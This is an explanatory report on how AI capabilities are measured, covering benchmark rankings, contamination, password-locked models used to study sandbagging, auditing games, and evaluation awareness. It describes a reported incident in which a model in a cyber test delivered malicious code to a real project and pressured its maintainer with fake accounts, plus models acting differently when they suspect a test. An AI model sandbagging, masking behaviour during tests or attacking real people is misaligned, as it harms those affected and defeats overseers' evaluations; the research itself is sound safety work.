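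### A different winner for each question

The model at the top of a ranking is rarely the best at everything. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of the base version of GPT-4 with Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 on four sets of medical questions.

| Subject | GPT-4 (base) | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical genetics | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Anatomy | 85.2% | 84.4% |
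| Professional medicine | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| College medicine | 80.9% | 83.2% |

GPT-4 ranks first when the four subjects are weighted equally, with an average of 89.2% to Med-PaLM 2's 88.7%. Med-PaLM 2 would rank first if the exam left out genetics. Using the better model for each subject would raise the average to 90.2%.

Fowler and colleagues applied the same idea to individual questions. They ran 21 models from 2025 and earlier on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts per question, and estimated each model's chance of success on each question. They then calculated the score of an ideal router, a program that sends every question to the model most likely to get it right. The router's gain over the top overall model reflects how often, and by how much, other models have a better chance on individual questions.

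The ideal router averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark. It raised the score from 94.0% to 99.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Fowler and colleagues summarise this as a 54% cut in errors, which makes it sound larger than it is. They calculated the percentage cut for each benchmark and then averaged the percentages, so easy benchmarks with few errors left strongly influence the result. On one set of C++ programming problems, a rise from 95.1% to 99.3% counts as an 86% cut. The rise on Terminal-Bench is twice as large in points but counts as only a 14% cut. Measured by the average scores, errors fell by a little over a third.

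Their method does avoid mistaking luck for skill. Suppose 21 models each have exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten attempts each, the luckiest will on average have about 79% right, which could be misread as the accuracy a router could reach. The true figure is 50%, because no model is better than the others. Fowler and colleagues found that this error could inflate accuracy by up to 8.7%. They corrected for it by estimating how the error shrinks with more attempts and, separately, by fitting a statistical model of question difficulty and model skill.

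The headline figure, an 82% cut in errors, also assumes a judge that costs nothing and always picks out a correct answer if any model gives one. That is roughly realistic for a program with a good set of tests. For a multiple-choice exam, the figure is very weak evidence, since 21 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.75^21). The 82% is best read as an upper limit on what a group of models could achieve. The router's smaller gain is better evidence that the order of models changes from question to question, although a real router would also make mistakes.

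Some of these differences may come from what companies choose to work on. Ho and colleagues compared each model's benchmark scores with the scores predicted from a single number for its overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation. Such differences also give whoever chooses the benchmarks for a combined ranking some influence over which model comes first.

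### When scores fall and the order survives

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are badly wrong as measures of capability. Paul separates claims about rank from claims about capability in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. A test only has to give consistent results to show that one model beats another. To show that a model has a general ability, the results must also hold on tasks unlike those in the test.

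Paul predicted that rewording the questions would not change the order of models, while new kinds of task would make scores collapse. Across 264,761 reworded questions, the rank correlation (*τ*) with the original rankings was above 0.9, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. The best score on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, fell from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third. The score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, but the models stayed in the same order.

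The evidence about rewording is strong and fits Epoch AI's finding that the wording of short questions now matters little. The evidence about new kinds of task is weaker. ARC-AGI can show only that scores collapsed, because a best score of 0.37% leaves almost no room to rank models. The only other evidence comes from two programming tests that have a lot in common.

Paul's *τ* of 0.9 doesn't contradict the 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues found, because Paul reworded questions within a benchmark, while Zhang and colleagues compared separate benchmarks, such as one on mathematics with one on medicine. A model's rank is fairly stable when the tester rewords the questions, but much less stable when the tester changes the subject.

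### Leaked answers and practice for the test

Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a share *c* of the answers has leaked, the model recites all of those, and it would solve a share *s* of the tasks honestly. If the leaked tasks are typical of the rest, then

measured score = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *s*

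If two models have trained on 20% of a benchmark's answers, one that would otherwise score 60% scores 68%, and one that would otherwise score 65% scores 72%. The gap narrows from five points to four, but the order stays the same. If only the weaker model has trained on those answers, it scores 68% and overtakes the better one, which still scores 65%. Contamination changes the order only when it is uneven. Outsiders can seldom tell how uneven it is, because companies keep much of their training data secret.

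SWE-bench Verified shows how leaks can combine with faulty marking. Epoch AI records that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaks make scores too high and faulty tests make them too low, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. A model that remembers the published solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution, so faulty tests may reward memory over skill. The 16-point fall in Paul's comparison is consistent with leaks but doesn't prove them, since SWE-bench Pro is also meant to be harder.

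Even if no test questions leak, a company can gain an advantage by training on tasks that resemble the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task specified precisely enough to be marked automatically is also suitable for reinforcement learning. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform. The training tasks may be so similar to the test that a high score is only weak evidence of how well a model would do messier work.

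The extra training used by Zhang and colleagues partly corrects this, because it gives every model the practice that only some had before. It does not correct for leaked answers, since a model that has memorised the test keeps that advantage however much the other models are trained. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the LiveBench benchmark tries to prevent leaks by drawing its questions from recent sources.

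### How large a lead has to be

LiveBench has a different weakness. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) assesses whether benchmarks can still separate the best models, using an index

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

where *R* is the gap across the top models divided by a measure of its uncertainty. An index near 1 means that the top models are too close to separate, and one near 0 means that their order is clear. LiveBench has an index of 0.99. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top models were within one point of each other, which makes *R* about 0.30 and the index 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam they were spread over 11.4 points, *R* was 1.23, and the index was 0.22. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, as *EvalSafetyGap* reports.

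The order of the top models on a saturated benchmark could change if testers just ran them again, and readers often get no warning. *EvalSafetyGap* cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The marking rule can hide differences between models even when the tasks are hard enough. If a task is to speed up a program and the reference solution runs in ten seconds, a pass-or-fail rule gives the same mark to a model that gets the program down to nine seconds and one that gets it down to two. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) examines benchmarks that published finer results for each run, and found that between 4% and 71% of runs had beaten the reference solution. ALE-Bench, whose official score is average performance in programming contests, separates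 its top ten models into three tiers. Converting the same runs to passes and failures removed that separation. Partial credit for work below the reference didn't restore it, because the best models differed mainly in how far they beat the reference.

For benchmarks that aren't saturated, Ho and colleagues' scale gives a rough idea of which leads are likely to survive a change of set-up. They found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other, which is about four months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. If the weaker model scores 50% on a benchmark and the slope *α* is set to 1, a gap of 0.2 units is a lead of about five points under their equation. On the same assumptions, the gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is a lead of about 24 points.

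A five-point lead can easily disappear when two models are tested in different set-ups. The choice of scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, so the trailing model could come out ahead if it had a good scaffold and the leader had a poor one. Larger token budgets are less likely to reverse the order when the leader is the newer model, since newer models tend to gain more from long runs.

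The most uneven changes in set-up affect only one of the models. The rule for counting blocked questions changed Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond by almost 38 points, which is more than GPT-5's estimated lead over GPT-4. The same rule would not have lowered the score of a model without a filter that blocks questions.

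## Can testers tell whether a model has shown all it can do?

Suppose a team spends a month trying prompts, tools and extra training on a model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks stops rising at 40%. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the model can do no better or the team's methods are too weak to get more out of it. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and finds that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have, so a team with poor methods could miss much of what a model can do.

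Researchers can check a method for finding hidden ability by trying it on a model whose hidden ability they already know. Few such cases have turned up by accident, so researchers have to build them for systematic experiments. In one accidental case, Perez and colleagues found that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who always used that introduction would have underrated those models.

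### Models with a planted ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that perform well only when the prompt includes a particular password. They trained a capable model on a strong model's answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor answers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia unless the prompt included the password.

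The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Since they could also run the model with the password, they knew what score a perfect method would reach:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, a method that raises the first score to 40% has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

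The first method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, but MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics usually unlocked the model's ability in the others too, even when each branch had its own password.

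Poor demonstrations worked much less well, however many the model received. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own scores with the password. A tester without the password would have seen scores rise and then level off, and could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which makes those results weaker evidence of what Claude 3 could do.

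The second method was reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In one version, the researchers generated 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this fifty times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, and in explaining mistakes in code, provided the locked model's answers were good enough to start with. It did worse in mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia, which is very bad at mathematics. If a locked model gets one problem in a thousand right, a round of 640 answers has a 53% chance (0.999^640) of containing no correct answer to reinforce.

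Real hidden abilities might be harder to recover than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues locked behind a password, because a password is a simple switch and they had installed it with a fairly short round of training. To check, they trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock present from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. A bigger worry is that the researchers had recently given their models a lot of practice at the strong answers. An ability that a model learned incidentally and has hardly used since may be harder to bring out.

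### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, a paper at the ICML conference, made the password lock harder to bypass. They added a technique called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by prompting, by fine-tuning and by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On a programming task with the harder lock, only fine-tuning worked. A team that had tested its prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have been much too confident that they would also reveal the model's programming ability.

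Fine-tuning takes effort and needs good examples, so researchers have looked for a substitute. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that edits the model's internal activity. The method learns from about forty pairs of recordings of that activity, with one recording in each pair made when the model is answering honestly and the other when it is underperforming. For password-locked models, the honest recordings came from running the model with its password. The paper tests the method on five kinds of lock. It did as well as fine-tuning in the main experiments, but reached the limit of its reliability with circuit breaking.

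A real tester would not have those recordings. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that a tester who knows the password has no need for elicitation. Its method instead learns from a partly unlocked version of the same model, which testers can produce without the password. This makes the test fairer. When a report gives a high recovery rate, it is worth checking whether the method relied on information a real tester would not have.

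### Finding out which models are hiding something

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that all their models were locked. Someone testing a new model doesn't know whether it has hidden abilities, and has to avoid false alarms as well as misses. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this problem using password-locked models as a stand-in for **sandbagging**, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse on at least one test unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to confuse the testers, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were locked.

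In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its certainty. Yew, one of the harmless models, was a copy of a small model the team already had for reference, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of that size, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

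Most of the wrong answers came from prompting. The blue team had assumed that a sandbagging model would gain much more from a good prompt than a harmless one would. But the harmless models often gained just as much, sometimes from prompts that had nothing to do with the task, and Cedar gained less than Yew. Detectors trained to find signs of dishonesty in the models' internal activity did better and gave high readings on Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

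In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks, and the team correctly identified it. In total, the team classified two of the five models correctly, still slightly worse than flipping a coin. The team ran out of time to try this training on Oak's weak spot, a set of hacking puzzles. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

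Training on one example of the tested task recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. It was less useful for identifying them, because one harmless model also gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond. But a tester who only wants the model's best score doesn't need to know why the score rose. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training routinely for now. Training on other tasks worked for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not for Oak, and training the models not to refuse requests worked for neither.

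The study involved one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, so it can't show how often such methods would succeed in general. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same Llama model.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Oak's password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by 35. By the formula above, the training recovered about 270% of the hidden ability. Either the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do, or the demonstration taught it something new.

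On one of the tests in the auditing game, the training clearly taught the models something. The models had to win or draw at noughts and crosses against a program that always responds the same way. After training on a single winning game, most scored close to 100%, since a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen.

A model can also learn a skill from the prompt itself, for example from a step-by-step explanation of long division. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore count a capability only if the model shows it when given a "reasonable" prompt, so a prompt that tests French translation can't include a French–English dictionary.

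The biggest dispute over whether training reveals a model's existing abilities or teaches it new ones concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the model's answers, usually in mathematics or programming. This training is behind much of the recent progress in AI reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when given enough attempts. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to solve problems it could already solve, without increasing the range of problems it can solve.

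*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current training mostly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve.

One reply is that when base models succeed only after many attempts, it is often luck. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.999^256). *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only the problems on which at least a share *τ* of the model's answers are correct. With *τ* at 10%, a model that gets a problem right once in 256 attempts gets no credit. This is a sensible correction for problems with short answers, but it matters less in programming, where a random guess almost never works.

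Another reply is that the overall score hides gains because losses cancel them out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve others that the base model could. When the researchers limited training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it. If this is right, the loss of range that Yue and colleagues found is partly a side effect of too much training on easy problems.

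A third reply rests on maze experiments. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images never solved a maze of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve mazes of about six steps, up from two, and it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, where the base model had consistently failed. The paper concludes that the base model had no valid solutions, however many attempts it made. That goes too far, because 512 failures on a maze are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%. But a rise from under 0.6% to about 10% is large, and most people would call it learning.

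*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the model's starting point, which makes these results easier to reconcile. A model may already produce complete solutions now and then, may know each of the steps but never put them together, or may lack some of the steps. In experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that already reached some complete solutions. When a model knew the steps but never combined them, the researchers first had to teach it to do so, and once it occasionally succeeded, reinforcement learning produced large gains. This also explains why reinforcement learning struggled to unlock the mathematics of a model that was imitating Pythia. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a similar current consensus, that training sharpens what the model can already do and may unlock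 new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

Part of the disagreement is about what "can" means. Someone who counts a 0.4% success rate as an ability will say that training revealed it, while someone who requires 10% will say that training created it. The required success rate is the threshold *δ*, and the experiments can't show where to set it.

### How much training did it take?

Testers can judge whether training taught a model a new skill or drew out one it already had by looking at how much data and training the improvement needed, much as Harding and Sharadin suggested. If a model improves greatly on thousands of programming problems after seeing one worked program, most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights, because a single program can't contain it. One of Greenblatt and colleagues' checks supports this reasoning. They trained locked models on answers from the weak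 model they were already imitating, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models were already producing, so they can hardly have taught the missing skill.

The measure works less well outside such clear cases. One demonstration was enough to win at noughts and crosses, but it supplied the whole solution. Locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU, even though they certainly had the ability, because the researchers had put it there. The number of examples needed depends on whether the model has the ability, but also on how much each example conveys and how firmly the ability is locked away. The type of training doesn't show whether the model already had the ability either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour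 it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does.

Testers can train a comparison model, known to lack the skill, on the same demonstrations. If it barely improves, the demonstrations probably don't teach the skill. The blue team did this with its small reference model, but that model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks after training on a single example. It gained the same amount when the example came from a programming test instead. It may have learned to lay out its answers better, or to take more care. It is hard to say whether that counts as a new ability, even when we know how much training the model had.

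There is no natural cut-off between these extremes. The distinction matters less to a tester who wants to know what someone with access to the weights could achieve, as long as that person could afford the same training.

### When a model holds back

The locked models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues expect that this could also happen outside an experiment. A model might underperform strategically to appear safer, a developer might train it to look weak, or careless safety training might suppress an ability without removing it. In each case, the score would still be a valid lower bound on the model's capability, but the true capability could be much higher.

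Redwood Research describes conditions that must hold before testers can rely on training to close that gap. A model that would underperform in the test must also underperform during training, or the training will have nothing to correct. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for the test. If the model held back on only one task, and that task was in the test half, training would not correct it. The demonstrations or the graders must also be good enough to show the difference between the model's best work and something worse. This will become harder if models surpass the experts who write the demonstrations.

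Human demonstrations can be a poor guide even for weaker models, because a model's best strategy may differ from a person's. Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills in which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than it would with its own methods.

There is also an argument that sandbagging would be hard to get away with. A model that underperforms on a few tasks will have an odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and one that underperforms on many gives its developers more chances to train the habit out. The first half of this argument assumes that testers know what pattern to expect, but they may not. Yew looked suspicious to the blue team only because the team had overestimated it.

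### When a model recognises the test

**Evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a score unrepresentative even if the model hides no ability. It matters most in tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. It matters less when a model solves a hard problem, since the solution demonstrates the ability whatever the model believed at the time.

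The clearest recent example began with an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

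In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models would do the same. They built 100 simulated hacking exercises, ran eight models through them, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models held back in the other runs.

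| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
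| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better values or may be better at noticing when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

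By a rough calculation, suspicion alone could explain the whole drop only if the newer model suspected a test in almost every run. Suppose it never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. If it suspected a test in 80% of runs, it would attack in 12% of all runs. To attack in only 1%, as Opus 5 did, it would have to suspect a test in about 98%. It therefore seems likely that something else improved too. The calculation can't settle this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the researchers had no independent way to check its reasoning.

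Awareness of being tested can also raise the attack rate. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody real is involved may attack more readily than it would on the real internet, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. The newer Claude models' rates may be too low because awareness can have the opposite effect, and a ranking by attack rate would compare the two as if they were equally accurate.

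The two scores of 0% also have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged an attack to be harmful or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier or if it were a more capable model. So a low score in a test of propensity can be due to a lack of ability, and unwillingness can likewise lower a score in a test of ability.

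Testers could not learn how the models would act just by questioning them. In reruns of the original incident, Mythos 5 often continued its attack in situations where, when questioned separately, it said the attack would harm a real person.

### When the score stops rising

Good experimental practice can rule out some of the errors described so far. UK AISI's researchers follow a structured checklist in all their elicitation experiments. They must first establish a baseline score, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study. They must then fix any glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that could help. They record what worked and what failed in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat experiments. The institute treats its norms for the more intuitive parts of the work as still developing.

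The protocol also requires testers to keep the test tasks separate from the ones used to develop the method. If fifty prompts each gave a model a 50% chance of success on every one of 100 tasks, the best of the fifty would be expected to score about 61% by luck alone. A team that reported this figure would overstate the model's ability by 11 points while believing it had found a better prompt. On fresh tasks, the model would score about 50% with the same prompt.

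If the score stops rising after a careful search, the team has good evidence that more searching of the same kind will achieve little. But this is weak evidence about the model's limit, as the locked models show. Scores levelled off when the demonstrations were poor, and prompts barely helped Cedar, yet in both cases the model had the ability and better training brought it out. Barnett and Thiergart add that the test tasks may be too narrow, and that a freer setting may allow approaches the evaluators never tried.

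A plateau in performance is stronger evidence that a model has shown all it can do when several different methods reach it, unless those methods share a weakness, such as relying on demonstrations written by people who can't do the task well.

Testers can also measure how often their methods miss something by running the same procedure on locked models of a similar size and kind. This takes many models. The training in the auditing game unlocked both of the sandbagging models in the main game, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a method that fails up to 78% of the time. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 locked models. If a method unlocked 48 independent models without a miss, its failure rate would be at most about 6% at the same confidence level. The paper's 48 models share three base models and four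 kinds of lock, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent models would. A low failure rate on planted abilities also would not guarantee the same rate on abilities that nobody planted.

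## What appears only after many attempts or under adversarial pressure?

A tester usually gives a model a handful of attempts at each task. After the model is released, users can keep trying for weeks, point out its mistakes, or look for a way around its safeguards, and some of them will get it to do tasks it failed in the test. A table of scores doesn't show whether a first attempt failed because the model lacks the ability, because it needs a long search or some guidance to reach the answer, or because its safeguards withhold an answer it could easily give.

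### Telling the reasons apart

When a model fails a task, the transcript is the easiest evidence to check. If it contains a refusal or a filter notice, safeguards probably caused the failure, whereas a long, mistaken calculation suggests that the problem was too hard. Transcripts can be misleading, though, because a safeguard may act without giving notice, as the Claude Fable 5 safeguard originally did.

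A more reliable check is to run the same weights with the safeguards switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it. AISI warns that the results do not reflect what the models do in public use, where the safeguards are on. If a model fails even with the safeguards off, the tester can rule them out as the cause but still has to find out whether the ability is missing or hard to elicit.

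Extra attempts can show that a model is able to do a task if some of them succeed, but they are less useful for telling whether a safeguard caused the failures, because refusals are partly random too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompt that a model refuses almost every time can still occasionally produce useful instructions. A success rate that rises with more attempts could therefore reflect either a hard problem or an imperfect safeguard, and the tester has to read the failed attempts to tell which.

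Some safeguards are meant to prevent a model from learning an ability at all. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning. This kind of safeguard cannot be switched off, but if further training brings the ability back, it is again hard to tell whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

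### Guided and single-prompt mathematics

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

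This shows that a model can produce a great deal of new mathematics with hardly any guidance. The remaining 3,600 or so problems aren't necessarily beyond the model, since some might need a second attempt, more computing or a hint, and some may require proving a false statement. Using a single prompt limits the human's help, but that prompt can still start a very long search by the model.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

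The proof shows what one expert and one model could do together, but not how much of the result depended on the expert, since a proof is equally correct whoever had the ideas. From Alpöge's account, his guidance seems to have mattered early on and much less at the end. To know whether it was essential or only saved time, someone would have to run the same model on the same problem many times without him, with at least as much computing. OpenAI's run has a known number of failures, but mathematicians who spend months guiding a model and get nowhere seldom announce it, so nobody can work out a success rate for guided work from its best-known success.

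Comparing the two cases with each other doesn't help much either. They involved different models, problems and budgets. A fair experiment would take a few hundred problems and try each one in four ways with the same model and the same number of tokens:

- a single long run from one prompt
- several fresh attempts
- a run in which a program replies "keep going" whenever the model stops
- a run in which a mathematician who doesn't know the answer reads the work and comments on it

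The gain from "keep going" would measure persistence, and any further gain from the mathematician would measure guidance. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*. They count a test as interactive only if what the model encounters next depends on what it has done, so a fixed series of messages of any length doesn't qualify.

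In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 puzzles, each a short and apparently contradictory story with a hidden explanation. All six scored 0% when they had to answer straight away. When they had 20 rounds in which to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an answer, their scores ranged from 4.3% for Qwen3-max to 30.4% for Gemini-3-flash. The researchers had chosen stories that nobody could work out from the text alone, so the zeros reflect missing information and aren't evidence that the models lacked reasoning ability.

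For 52 hard mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues compared 20 rounds of questions to a judge with independent attempts that used about as many tokens. They concluded that the independent attempts understated what the models could do. But the judge was another model that had the reference solution. With four possible replies to each question, 20 replies can distinguish about a trillion possibilities (4^20). Alpöge could not give such guidance, because nobody knew the proof. Matching the tokens also limited each model to between one and eight attempts, so the comparison did not test much persistence. The experiment is good evidence for the value of a guide who knows the answer, but provides little evidence about the value of a guide who doesn't.

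Even that kind of help doesn't always raise scores much. In another of their tests, models rebuilt a web page from an incomplete description while a judge compared each version with the original. Twenty rounds of yes-or-no answers raised Grok-4.1-fast's score from 53.2 to 57.1, but Kimi-k2's only from 48.9 to 49.0.

### When a longer conversation makes things worse

More conversation can also lower performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. For example, a school problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs became five messages, starting with the question and adding one fact at a time. A second model acted as the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran fifteen models ten times on each instruction, both whole and split.

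Models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. The rewording explains little of this drop, since models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a list. The drop came mainly from the gradual delivery, and in a smaller experiment two messages were enough to cause it. Models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their early answers.

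Laban and colleagues separated two parts of the loss. If *S* is the set of scores from the ten runs of one instruction, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, the best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. Good runs therefore remained fairly good, but bad runs became much more common. A user who restarts the conversation several times and can recognise a good answer should see a much smaller drop in performance than the average.

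All fifteen models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. The table shows four of the more recent models. Its last two columns also include school mathematics and tasks that require calling software tools.

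| Model | Code, one message | Code, several | Database queries, one message | Database queries, several | All tasks, one message | All tasks, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 94% | 43% | 93% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 99% | 42% | 98% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 93% | 36% | 96% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 94% | 42% | 95% | 61% |

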